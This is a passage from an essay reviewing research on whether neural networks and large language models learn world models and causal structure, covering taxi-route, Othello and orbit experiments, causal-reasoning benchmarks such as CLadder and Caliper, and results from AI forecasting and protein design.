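Making legal moves can be a very weak test of whether a model tracks the state of a game. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, where a move is legal if the column isn't full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps track of nothing makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

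Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated three kinds of routes: shortest routes, slight variations on them, and random walks. Each sequence gave the start, the destination and a list of compass directions. The networks, which had up to 1.5 billion parameters, almost always chose a legal turn. The one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and end points.

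Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the networks treated two routes to the same intersection as equivalent. If two taxis at that intersection have the same destination, any continuation that is legal for one is legal for the other. The network trained on random walks passed this test half the time, and the one trained on shortest routes passed it 10% of the time.

They also used a program to draw the street map that the random-walk network's routes implied. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. To test whether a few errors could have caused this, they took correct routes, added random errors at the same rate, and drew another map, which looked much more like Manhattan.

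Finally, they replaced some of the networks' turns with other legal turns, chosen at random. This table gives the percentage of routes that stayed valid:

| Share of turns replaced | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 | 99 |
| 1% | 69 | 99 |
| 10% | 8 | 100 |
| 50% | 0 | 97 |
| 75% | 0 | 74 |

A detour is an intervention in Pearl's sense, because someone other than the network chooses the turn. In the shortest-route data, a taxi at a given corner with a given destination nearly always turns the same way, so the data contain few examples of what follows a different turn. A random walk is more like a randomized trial, because the turns vary for reasons that have little to do with the destination. The random-walk dataset was also about 30 times as large as the shortest-route dataset. But the network trained on variations of the shortest route had ten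 times as much data as the shortest-route network and did slightly worse than it on detours.

The same contrast appeared in Othello. Li and colleagues had also trained a network on championship games, and Vafa and colleagues found that it failed immediately when they forced unexpected moves on it. The network trained on random games played almost perfectly whichever moves they forced.

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) reported in *World Modeling in Transformers* that the random-walk taxi network contained a good map. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. To test whether the network used this information, they took rides one turn from the destination and replaced the internal pattern for the taxi's intersection with the pattern for another intersection, where a different turn was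 correct. The network chose the turn that was correct for the new intersection in 93% of 200 tests. It never chose that turn without the edit, and it did so only 8% of the time with random patterns.

Beckmann and colleagues argue that the network makes errors because it loses track of the current intersection. It represents about 4,500 intersections in far fewer dimensions, so their patterns overlap. When a long ride is still far from its destination, which almost never happens in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the signal for a wrong one can take over. Constantly reinforcing the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success under forced detours from 63% to 72%. The weakened signal therefore explains a good part, but not all, of the trouble with detours.

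So the strange-looking map was misleading about what the random-walk network had learned, but it was more accurate for the other networks. Beckmann and colleagues could read only 13% of intersections to the same standard in the network trained on shortest routes.

The training task matters as well as the data. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict its own next internal state along with the next turn. On the same taxi rides, this network learned a more consistent map and performed better on detours than one trained the ordinary way.

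### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions because he knew that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation, which also applies to falling apples and tides. In the 2025 study that included the Othello tests, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained on orbits would learn Newton's law or only how to predict positions.

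They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system, and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law makes proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

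The force predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five didn't include distance. When Vafa and colleagues gave a predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law from its predictions.

The test was harder than it looks. A heavy planet and a light one can follow nearly identical orbits, so a record of positions barely reveals the planet's mass, which is one of the quantities in the formula. But this doesn't explain why distance was missing, since the positions do reveal distance.

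Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a more mundane problem in how the original network's coordinates were encoded. The encoding divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each its own token, with nothing to indicate which intervals were close together. Even after long training, the network had learned the intervals' order only roughly, which makes distances hard to calculate. The researchers trained new networks on simpler orbits around a single sun, with ordinary numbers as coordinates.

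They also varied how many past positions the network could use. Over a short interval Δt, the next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + a(Δt)²,

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue in a straight line, and the last one bends the path toward the sun. A network that can see only two positions therefore has to compute something equivalent to gravity. One that can see 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

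In the network with two positions, probes for the gravitational force accounted for 99.9% of its variation, compared with about 90% in the network with 100. Probes for the dimensions of the ellipse accounted for about 90% of their variation with two positions and 99.8% with 100. This pattern is what we would expect from the equation, but Liu and colleagues didn't edit the activity to confirm that the networks use these quantities.

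The network that fitted ellipses also predicted better, because a long record averages out small errors. Training on prediction therefore did not push it toward Newton's approach. If a collision knocked a planet onto a new path, the Newtonian network should need only two positions from after the collision, while a network that fits one ellipse to a long record would combine positions from the old and new orbits. No training sequence contained a collision, so training did not penalize ellipse fitting for this error.

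### Text about interventions

The closest experiment to the question of what text can teach about causes is by Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*. They invented a simple language for describing interventions in artificial causal systems. Each system has four variables, and each variable follows the rule

Vⱼ = wⱼⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼVᵢ + Uⱼ,

where the sum runs over the variables that come before Vⱼ. The constant wⱼⱼ and the weights wᵢⱼ can each be −1, 0 or 1, and Uⱼ is a small random background term. A weight of 0 means that one variable has no direct effect on the other. There are ten of these numbers in a system, which makes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible systems.

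The training text had two kinds of strings, each beginning with a four-letter code that named a system. DATA strings recorded what happened on one occasion, often after an intervention had set one or two variables to particular values. INFERENCE strings gave some observations and usually some interventions, followed by the correct answer to a counterfactual question about what value each variable would have had and how uncertain that value is.

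Suppose the rule for V₂ is V₂ = V₁ + 1 + U₂, and somebody observes that V₁ is 2 and V₂ is 3.2. The background term U₂ must have been 0.2. If V₁ had been −1 instead, V₂ would have been −1 + 1 + 0.2, or 0.2. This is the same reasoning as with Anna's headache.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained a 12-layer transformer on two kinds of strings for 58,049 of the systems: DATA strings, which report what happened in a system, and strings with worked counterfactuals. The training text for the other 1,000 systems contained only DATA strings. They then tested the model on 10,000 counterfactual questions and measured how far its answers were from the true values. They compared these errors with those of a baseline that always gives the average answer.

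| | Baseline's average error | Network's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with both kinds of strings | 2.340 | 0.017 |
| Systems with DATA strings only | 2.237 | 0.016 |

The network did just as well on the 1,000 systems for which it had never seen a counterfactual answer. It must have learned the rules of those systems from noisy reports and combined them with a method of reasoning it had learned from other systems. This refutes the strong claim that a network trained only to predict the next token can learn only correlations. The result doesn't conflict with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the training text contained reports of interventions and correct counterfactuals.

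The experiment is easier than it might seem because the causal order is the same in every system. V₁ can affect V₂ but not the reverse, and every other pair also has a fixed direction. The network only had to learn whether there was an effect and whether it was positive or negative, not which variable was the cause. With the order fixed and no hidden common causes, a statistician could estimate all the weights without any interventions, so we can't tell how much the reports of interventions helped. To find out, somebody would have to repeat the experiment with systems whose order varies, once with interventions in the text and once without.

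Butkus and Kriegeskorte also looked for the causal rules inside the network. Linear probes could read the constant for V₁ almost perfectly, but their best accuracy for the other nine numbers was between 50% and 77%, compared with 33% for guessing. Since the network's answers were nearly perfect, it presumably has the rest of the information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

In one example, they edited the network's activity so that the probe indicated an effect of V₁ on V₂ where there had been none. The network's answers then matched those for a system with that effect. This is encouraging, but they made the edit at the third layer, where the probe for that weight was right only about 40% of the time, so the results on the 1,000 systems are better evidence.

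*Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) reports that small transformers can also answer such questions about a system they first encounter in the prompt. Their success depended on the variety of the training data and on having enough layers.

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) describes 45 tiny networks trained on sequences from a known causal graph with hidden causes. In contexts missing from their training, the networks' predictions still followed the pattern that the graph implies: once a common cause is known, its effects carry no further information about each other. But other causal graphs can imply the same pattern, so these predictions alone don't show that a network has learned the right graph.

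### Learning to experiment by reading

Reading may teach someone how to investigate a new system even if it teaches them no facts about that system. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) compare this to becoming a scientist by reading a textbook about past experiments and then running new ones.

One study trained a network on records of an expert working with five variables, A to E, whose causal connections changed from one episode to the next. The expert first set each variable in turn and noted the effects, then chose the best intervention for making a given variable as large as possible. The network learned only to predict the expert's actions.

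In the training records, D never affected E, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then let the network run its own experiments in systems where D was the strongest influence on E. It found the connection and scored close to the maximum. Its choices matched the expert's much better than they matched simpler strategies, such as repeating whichever experiment had produced the highest value or choosing the variable most correlated with the target. Observing the new system without experimenting was not enough.

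Explanations helped when the records alone were ambiguous. In another task, the rewarded object was always the odd one out in color, shape and texture at once, so no number of examples could show which property mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape went on to choose by shape when the three properties no longer coincided, and those that learned explanations about texture chose by texture.

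Lampinen and colleagues tried a text version of the task on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. In the four worked examples in its prompt, the relevant property was always one of two, such as color or shape. Chinchilla could then experiment successfully when the third property was the relevant one, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

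They point out that passive learning need not rely on observational data, a distinction that critics of language models often miss. Learning is passive if the learner has no influence over the data, but that data can include the results of experiments other people ran. They also note that their systems were small and simple, and that learners who can act during training usually learn better.

### Facts that follow from other facts

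A network can predict accurately and still be unable to draw simple conclusions. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) describes artificial worlds in which a network learns where various actions lead from each of 1,024 places. In one world, "left" and "right" undo each other. If the training data show that going left from place 2 leads to place 1, the network should be able to infer that going right from place 1 leads to place 2, even if it has never seen that step.

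With ordinary training, in which the sequences named every place along the way, networks learned all the steps they had seen but got under 1% of the missing ones right. Bigger networks and longer training didn't help. Detkov and Thomson then used the same paths but removed the intermediate places from the input, leaving only the starting place and the actions. Average accuracy on the missing steps rose to 96% across three kinds of rule.

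If the text always names the current place, a network can store each step as a separate fact. Its internal result for "left from 2" then doesn't have to resemble its internal pattern for place 1, even though that step leads to place 1. If the network has to continue from a place the text hasn't named, it must produce a usable pattern for that place itself. Whatever it has learned about place 1 then also applies when it gets there by moving left from 2.

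The effect also appeared in language models fine-tuned on facts about families. Some were trained on sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", and others on sentences like "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". When asked for grandparents that the text hadn't stated, the second group was right 73% of the time, and the first group almost never was. Neither group learned to infer children from parents, which is harder because a parent can have several children.

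Leaving out intermediate steps made the network infer them here, whereas earlier evidence suggested that omissions in text mislead learners. Ordinary writing constantly omits such steps. A recipe, for example, says to fold in the beaten egg whites without describing the bowl after each step. But the benefit had limits. In one artificial world, accuracy fell from 95% for conclusions that followed directly from the data to 49% for those that required one earlier conclusion and 15% for those that required two. Training on longer paths improved the last two figures.

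### From artificial sequences to ordinary text

The networks mostly learned the distinctions that affected their predictions during training. Random walks contain many different turns from the same corner, so the network trained on them had to learn where each turn leads. Shortest routes lack this variety, and the network trained on orbits could predict them using only ellipses. This supports Pietsch's view that the variety of cases matters more than their number. It also means that a test of ordinary prediction can't show whether a network would handle an intervention unless the test sequences include interventions.

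Ordinary text is varied and describes many interventions. It also contains explanations, which the training data for the Othello, taxi and orbit networks lacked. In these respects a language model has better training data than those networks had.

In other respects, a language model's training text is much worse than the data in these experiments. The taxi sequences record every turn, and the Othello games list every move. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's strings always specify which system they describe and use different words for observing a value and setting it. A newspaper, by contrast, may report that people who take vitamins live longer without making clear whether researchers handed out the vitamins or just asked people what they took. The model has to infer this from the wording, and sometimes the article doesn't contain the answer.

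Text also comes from people with their own beliefs, which may be wrong. Networks can track several sources at once. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) found that transformers trained on sequences from interacting agents hold separate information about each agent, and that replacing this information changes the transformers' predictions in the expected way. But those agents aren't writers describing a world that the network can't see.

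None of these networks learned from narrators who leave out what readers would take for granted. An experimenter could test the effect of such omissions in Othello by having simulated commentators mention only surprising moves, then measuring how much of the board a network still recovers.

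## Tests of causal reasoning in large language models

Large language models did learn from writers who leave out what their readers take for granted. Nobody can list everything their training text states, so researchers mostly test them with questions. These can call on three different abilities:

| Ability | Sample question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a causal fact | Does altitude affect temperature, or does temperature affect altitude? | The training text |
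| Deriving an answer from a causal description | Quab causes blaong, and blaong causes wahrg. Does quab cause wahrg? | The question |
| Inferring causes from data | A and B each correlate with C but not with each other, and there are no hidden causes. Does A cause C? | The data and a method |

Only the recall question directly tests what the text distribution contains. A model could answer the other two perfectly in a world where altitude had no effect on temperature, because each question supplies all the facts specific to its problem. Those answers are only indirect evidence about what text contains, since the model may have learned the method of reasoning by reading.

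Many tests mix causal reasoning with recall. Even when a question gives all the probabilities needed to work out whether smoking causes cancer, a model can answer it from memory.

### Naming the cause in known pairs

In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues reported that GPT-4 correctly identified the cause in 97% of the Tübingen pairs, a public collection of paired measurements such as altitude and temperature. GPT-4 scored higher than the best earlier programs, but the tasks differed because those programs received only the measurements and GPT-4 received only the variable names.

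Data alone are sometimes enough to identify which of two variables is the cause. Suppose X is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and Y is X plus an independent random amount between 0 and 1. Whatever X is, Y spreads over a range 1 wide. But if Y is close to 0, X must be close to 0, while if Y is 1, X could be anything from 0 to 1. The range of X depends on Y, so the data don't fit a model in which Y causes X and X is Y plus independent noise. *Enhancing Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) cites a theorem that guarantees such an asymmetry for linear relations when the noise isn't normally distributed. It also describes experiments that separate the contributions of prior knowledge and data to a language model's performance, with a baseline in which the model has neither and must guess.

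GPT-4's 97% score measured prior knowledge. It is decent evidence that text contains many everyday causal facts, which hardly anyone doubts, but it doesn't show that a model could identify a cause nobody had written about.

### Causal parrots

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) proposed that large language models can succeed on tests of causal reasoning because text can state causal facts outright. They point out that the causal hierarchy theorem doesn't rule out such successes for the same reason.

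Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates, probably because wealth increases both. Suppose each country has independent 50% chances of being rich, liking chocolate and valuing science. Only rich countries that like chocolate eat a lot of it, and only rich countries that value science win many prizes. A quarter of all countries then win many prizes, but half of the chocolate eaters do. Someone with only these figures can't rule out that chocolate helps, but someone who has also read that wealth explains the pattern knows that handing out chocolate would leave the share of countries winning many prizes at a quarter.

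Zečević and colleagues conjecture that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because its training text stated the answer and repeating it lowered the training loss. This implies that text contains a good deal of causal structure, in the form of statements, but that models get no further than repeating those statements. People sometimes cite the conjecture as if it meant that text lacks causal structure.

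A correct answer that appeared in no training text would count against the conjecture, unless luck could explain it. Zečević and colleagues ran a small test of this kind, using the invented words "quab", "blaong" and "wahrg" in short causal chains. GPT-3 got none of the six questions right, and GPT-4 got all six. Defenders of the conjecture could reply that GPT-4 only had to apply a general rule for such chains, which text does state. But if general rules count as causal facts, then a person who learned statistics from a textbook would also count as a parrot. The small network that answered counterfactual questions about 1,000 artificial systems is stronger evidence against the conjecture as stated, because it had not seen a counterfactual answer for any of them.

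Stories about everyday objects provide a test closer to ordinary text. In *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in LLMs*, Musker and Pavlick (2024) gave three models stories that psychologists had written for people. In one, Jane ties thick cloth to a stick to wipe up a spill, and John later uses the object. Other versions change one detail, such as using plastic bags instead of cloth or giving Jane a different reason for making the object. According to the psychologists' theory, the maker's purpose affects the result only through the object's physical structure, so it should matter little to a reader who already knows what the object is made of.

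GPT-4's ratings followed this pattern and correlated at 0.92 with people's. GPT-3 and Falcon-40B showed no clear sign of it, though GPT-3 seemed to use the word "mop" competently. Few texts can have explained that a mop's history matters less than its materials, so GPT-4 probably inferred this from how people write about tools. However, the study covered only three objects, and the psychologists had published it in 2004, so GPT-4's training data may have included descriptions of it.

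### Questions that contain all the facts

*CLadder* (2023), by Jin, Chen and colleagues, was an early attempt to test reasoning separately from recall. Its roughly 10,000 yes-or-no questions cover all three of Pearl's levels (seeing, acting and imagining). Each question describes which variables affect which and gives some probabilities. As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes, the question contains all the information needed to answer it.

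One question concerns patients whom doctors assign to a drug treatment, though not everyone takes the drugs they are assigned. Freckles occur in 30% of the patients without the assignment and 29% of those with it. The shares who take all their assigned drugs are 18% and 59%. Does taking the drugs increase the chance of freckles? Patients who take their drugs may differ from the others in hidden ways, so comparing takers with non-takers would be unreliable. But if assignment affects freckles only through taking the drugs, the effect is

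(0.29 − 0.30) / (0.59 − 0.18) = −0.024.

The drugs lower the chance of freckles by about 2.4 percentage points, at least among patients who took them because of the assignment, so the answer is no.

In the original tests, GPT-4 scored 62% and Meta's first LLaMA model scored 44%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4's modest success might have come from doing some of the reasoning or from using prior information about freckles and drugs.

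### Replacing the names

In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations by replacing variable names with placeholders such as X₁ and X₂, while keeping the causal graph, probabilities and correct answer the same. A model that works from the graph and the numbers should do equally well on both versions. They tested fourteen models (the abstract still gives nine), from Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, to Qwen3-Max, with about a trillion.

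They also used two collections without causal graphs. CRASS has 274 four-option questions about what would have happened in a hypothetical situation, and e-CARE has questions about everyday causes and effects. Their program replaced every noun in these questions. The table gives average accuracy in percent. It covers only questions about interventions for CLadder, and leaves out one small model that always gave the same answer for CRASS and e-CARE.

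| | Original | Placeholders | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, smaller models | 61.8 | 54.2 | 7.6 |
| CLadder, larger models | 64.2 | 57.5 | 6.7 |
| CRASS, smaller models | 74.8 | 47.8 | 27.0 |
| CRASS, larger models | 91.6 | 62.0 | 29.6 |
| e-CARE, smaller models | 68.3 | 57.2 | 11.1 |
| e-CARE, larger models | 81.1 | 63.0 | 18.1 |

Yu and Zhou conclude that these models show little evidence of structural causal reasoning once placeholders replace the familiar words. But the biggest losses in the table are the weakest evidence for this. CRASS and e-CARE test whether people or models can apply what they know about things, and the placeholders hide which things a question is about. For example, a question might state that somebody dropped a glass on a stone floor and ask what happened. After the replacement, somebody has dropped an X₂ on an X₃. The X₂ could be a feather, so even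 a perfect reasoner would do worse.

CLadder is the fairer test because its questions supply the graph and the numbers, but replacing words with placeholders sometimes damaged the questions. In the placeholder version of the freckles question, as printed, X₃ replaces "freckles", but the final sentence asks about X₂, which stands for "treatment". One model went from 99.5% confidence in the right answer on the original question to 52.7% confidence in the wrong answer on this version, which is fairly reasonable given the mismatch.

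Yu and Zhou acknowledge that some replacements are ungrammatical but argue that grammar can't be the main cause of the losses, because the losses depend on the topic. On average, the smaller models lost 21 points on stories about vaccines and 12 on stories about smoking, but gained almost 9 on stories about water. This suggests that the models were relying on what they had read about vaccines and smoking, although the replacements could also have garbled some stories more than others.

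Two other checks are less informative because the smaller models had little accuracy to lose. Their accuracy did not fall on questions about seeing, but it had been only 51% to begin with. It also did not fall on CLadder questions that already used invented words, where most of them were close to chance or gave nearly the same answer every time.

On the smaller models, Yu and Zhou tried three ways of prompting for better answers:

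- A prompt from the CLadder paper asks the model to work through four steps: the graph, the type of question, the necessary adjustment and the calculation. Nearly half the responses contained no usable answer.
- A form asks the model to list the graph's arrows and write out the intervention before answering. It reduced the average loss from 7.0 points to 3.8, but mainly because accuracy with the original names fell from 62.6% to 57.2%.
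- Five worked examples before the question reduced the loss to 1.4 points, again mostly by lowering scores on the original questions. The exception was the biggest of the five models, Qwen2.5-14B, which rose to 72.2% on the placeholder questions, above its usual score with the real names.

In the main tests, the models had to answer with a single token, and any explanation came afterward. Few people could do the freckles calculation without working through it first, either. Yu and Zhou also tested DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Its accuracy on CLadder fell by 3.2 points, about half as much as that of the other large models. About a fifth of its responses contained no usable answer, but its accuracy fell whether or not the researchers counted those as wrong.

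### Stories that conflict with common knowledge

Another way to separate recall from reasoning is to use stories that contradict familiar causal facts. In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models write short stories from known causal chains, then asked whether one event in a story had caused another. In one story, a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which makes a woman unusually cheerful, which improves her thinking, so within the story the stressful job made her happier.

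They also built chains from a database of causal claims collected from the web. Some of these stories use sentences a model wrote, and others use sentences from web pages. To find conflicts, they asked the model whether it would be atypical for one event to affect the other. The table gives accuracy in percent for GPT-4o, the model they mainly report on.

| | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Answer from the model's graph |
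|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model, no conflict | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Written by a model, conflict | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| Web sentences, no conflict | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Web sentences, conflict | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

For the last column, the model extracted a causal graph of the whole story, and a program then read the answer from the graph. The high scores show that GPT-4o could work out the causal relations described in the story, but when asked about one pair of events, it often relied on its training rather than the story. In a related experiment on the order of events, the model's own graph no longer helped when the model was also given the story.

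The figures for web sentences probably exaggerate the problem. Those stories join sentences from separate sources, and when A causes B and B causes C, A doesn't always cause C. For example, one chain runs from higher prices to reduced demand to lower prices, and a reader could doubt that higher prices cause lower prices without misunderstanding the story.

GPT-4o's performance also depended on the order in which a story presented events. It did well when the story mentioned causes before effects, but much worse when the story began with a charity fundraiser and worked back to the wine tasting and art exhibition that had led to it. The model seems to have treated whichever event came first as the cause. That is a reasonable guess for most text, but here the story identified the causes explicitly with "because of" and "as a result of".

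These results suggest that text carries information about causal relations, a point Yamin and colleagues don't emphasize. Familiar causal relations could interfere with GPT-4o's reasoning about the stories only because the model had learned them, presumably in large part from text. The errors show that it applied this knowledge in the wrong place.

### Whether people do better

People also reason worse about abstract or unbelievable content. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. Most fail when the rule is about letters and numbers but succeed when it is about who is old enough to drink beer. We don't conclude from this that people can't reason, so a model's lower accuracy with placeholders doesn't show that the model can't reason.

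This seems right but incomplete. People can usually overcome the difficulty if they have time and paper, so a fair comparison would let models work through the problem too.

In the study of conflicting stories, three graduate students read 150 of the stories and recovered the correct causal order more than 98% of the time. But their task was to reconstruct the whole chain, which GPT-4o also did well. Yamin and colleagues don't report how people did on the quick questions about single pairs, where the model failed.

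### Reasoning models of 2026

In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used CLadder's generator to make 9,866 new questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 81.4% of them correctly without reasoning first and 94.7% with reasoning. With reasoning, it also scored 94.1% on CLadder's original questions with invented words and 95.2% on those that contradict common sense, so unfamiliar names and surprising facts made almost no difference. The invented words differ from Caliper's placeholders, but these scores make the view that models fail without familiar words largely out of date.

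Clarke and colleagues nevertheless doubt that the models are reasoning causally. They suspect that CLadder questions were in the training data and that the models learned shortcuts from them. Comparing the first two percentages is enough to answer many questions about the effect of an action. In the freckles question these are 30% and 29%, so the shortcut gives the correct answer, that the drugs don't increase freckles. It fails on a similar question about whether having a sister increases the chance of low cholesterol. A random forest, a simple program that combines many small decision trees, scored 87% using only features such as the question's length, a few of its numbers and whether it contains words like "decrease".

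Removing the description of the causal graph from the questions lowered the scores of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This small drop is weaker evidence than it seems that the models ignore the graph, because a sensible reader given only the percentages in the question would assume the most ordinary arrangement of causes and usually be right. A better test would change the graph so that the same percentages require a different answer.

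Without some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues expected them to do no better than guessing, but some of the questions don't require numbers. In one type, two variables both affect a third, and the question is whether one of the two affects the other. The answer is always no. This is a flaw in the generator, as Clarke and colleagues say, but anyone who understood the graph would give the same answer.

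Their most worrying evidence comes from deleting single tokens. Removing "hard" from "hard-working" in one question took GPT-5.2 from always right to almost always wrong, though the deletion doesn't change the problem. On a nearly identical question about other variables, the same model was right only 8% of the time.

If the models relied on the same shortcuts as the random forest, they should do best where those shortcuts work best. The detailed results show almost the opposite. This table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the GPT models reasoning before they answer:

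| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two causes of a third variable | 100.0 | 58.6 | 94.5 | 69.7 |
| Effect on those who received a treatment | 99.0 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 88.3 |
| Counterfactuals with no element of chance | 48.6 | 88.9 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| All questions | 86.8 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 93.5 |

The random forest answered every question of the first type correctly, but two of the three GPT models did rather badly on them. On counterfactuals with no element of chance, such as whether a bell would have rung if nobody had pressed the button, the random forest did no better than guessing, while the GPT models scored about 90% or more. The GPT models may well have seen CLadder questions in training, and subtler shortcuts could exist, but these results are more consistent with a model that mostly works out its answers than with one that matches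 surface patterns.

Clarke and colleagues also report that every commercial model they tried scored close to 50% on CounterBench, a newer collection of counterfactual questions, while their random forest scored 79%. The commercial models' scores hardly differ between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, or with and without reasoning, although these models differ enormously on other tests. Something about the questions, or the instruction to answer in one word, may therefore explain the low scores, though they could also mean that success on CLadder doesn't carry over to similar problems.

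High scores on CLadder are evidence of reasoning skill, and developers can improve that skill without giving a model any new text about vaccines or other real-world subjects. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) reports that further training on generated causal problems improved a 14-billion-parameter model's performance on several other causal tests, including CLadder.

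### Finding causes in data

Jin, Liu and colleagues introduced a test called Corr2Cause in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023). Its questions resemble the one about A, B and C, giving correlations but no measurements. The models of the time did little better than chance.

Newer tests provide data to analyze. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) generates a causal model, a story that describes it and a table of simulated measurements. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate. Soil permeability, which nobody has measured, affects both whether they irrigate and how much soil they lose. The agent has to say which measured variables it must not adjust for when estimating the effect of irrigation on erosion, or whether adjustment can work at all. Adjustment can't work here because nothing in the table can stand in for permeability.

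OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% of this test's tasks with right-or-wrong answers, compared with 81.0% for GPT-5.5. In some of these tasks, the right response was to decline to give an estimate. Replacing the stories and variable names left results stable, so models weren't simply recalling facts about farming. But the stories describe what affects what, so an agent gets much of the causal structure from reading and uses the data to measure the size of the effects.

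*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to find causal structure by experiment. In the harder test, the output of a simulated system, such as a greenhouse or data center, has dropped. The agent can choose from about 25 controls and has 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a repair. The names and units are realistic, but Chen and colleagues assigned each control's causal role at random, so an agent that has learned about greenhouses from text still has to test which control matters.

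GPT-6 Astra found a working repair and correctly explained the fault in 43% of the systems. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and every open-weight model stayed below 4%. The ranking was very different in an easier test, where agents receive the causal question they have to answer, so a model that answers causal questions well evidently may not be good at working out which ones to ask. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best on this test, scoring up to 90% on the main questions, while GPT-6 Astra scored between 41% and 77%, depending on how the researchers set up the agent.

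Because the roles were randomly assigned, an agent's success or failure on the repair test doesn't show how accurately text describes greenhouses. At most, text could have taught the agent how to investigate. Chen and colleagues traced where the investigations went wrong and found that agents almost always recommended a working repair once they had tried one. The strongest models usually tested the right controls but often missed the right dose or combination. GPT-6 Astra repaired systems with two independent faults only 6% of the time.

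## What the performance of deployed systems shows

Most tests of causal reasoning compare responses with an answer written in advance, so a garbled question, like some of those in Caliper, could make a sensible response count as wrong. Three results from late 2026 avoid this problem because success was determined by later events in forecasting, laboratory measurements in protein design and a physics simulator in robot control. These results are better evidence about the systems than about text, because the systems learn from more than text.

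### Forecasting

Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs tournaments in which professional forecasters and AI programs ("bots") give probabilities for future events. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), an AI forecaster is usually a commercial model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a scaffold, a program that leads it through a long research process with prompts and tools.

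In the spring 2026 season, Metaculus put 99 questions to both professional forecasters and bots, and hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. A typical tournament question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus then combined ten professionals' forecasts into a team forecast and did the same for ten bots, which it had picked for their results on other questions.

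A team's score depends on the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Suppose the bots give an event a 60% chance, the professionals give it 50%, and it happens. The bots then lead on that question by 100 × ln(0.6/0.5), or about 18 points.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals finished the summer season ahead by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times out of ten. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Human professionals still took the top four individual places. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a different benchmark.

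A good forecast doesn't require knowledge of causes, though. In the earlier example, taking a pill predicted a headache at noon even though the pills cured headaches. A bot can estimate Tesla's deliveries from past quarters and analysts' figures without knowing how a price cut would affect sales. Metaculus also told its own bots in their prompt that the world usually changes slowly. Professionals know this too, so that rule alone can't explain the near tie. A better test of causal knowledge would have both teams forecast the results of unpublished randomized experiments.

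### Protein design

Protein design is closer to Pearl's questions about acting, because the designer must predict what a molecule would do if somebody made it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, describes general-purpose models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code.

In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 designed very small proteins to bind to a chosen site on one of five human proteins. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* that a partner company, Onava, made 322 of the designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound their targets. Eighteen of the 35 were for one target, and another target had only one.

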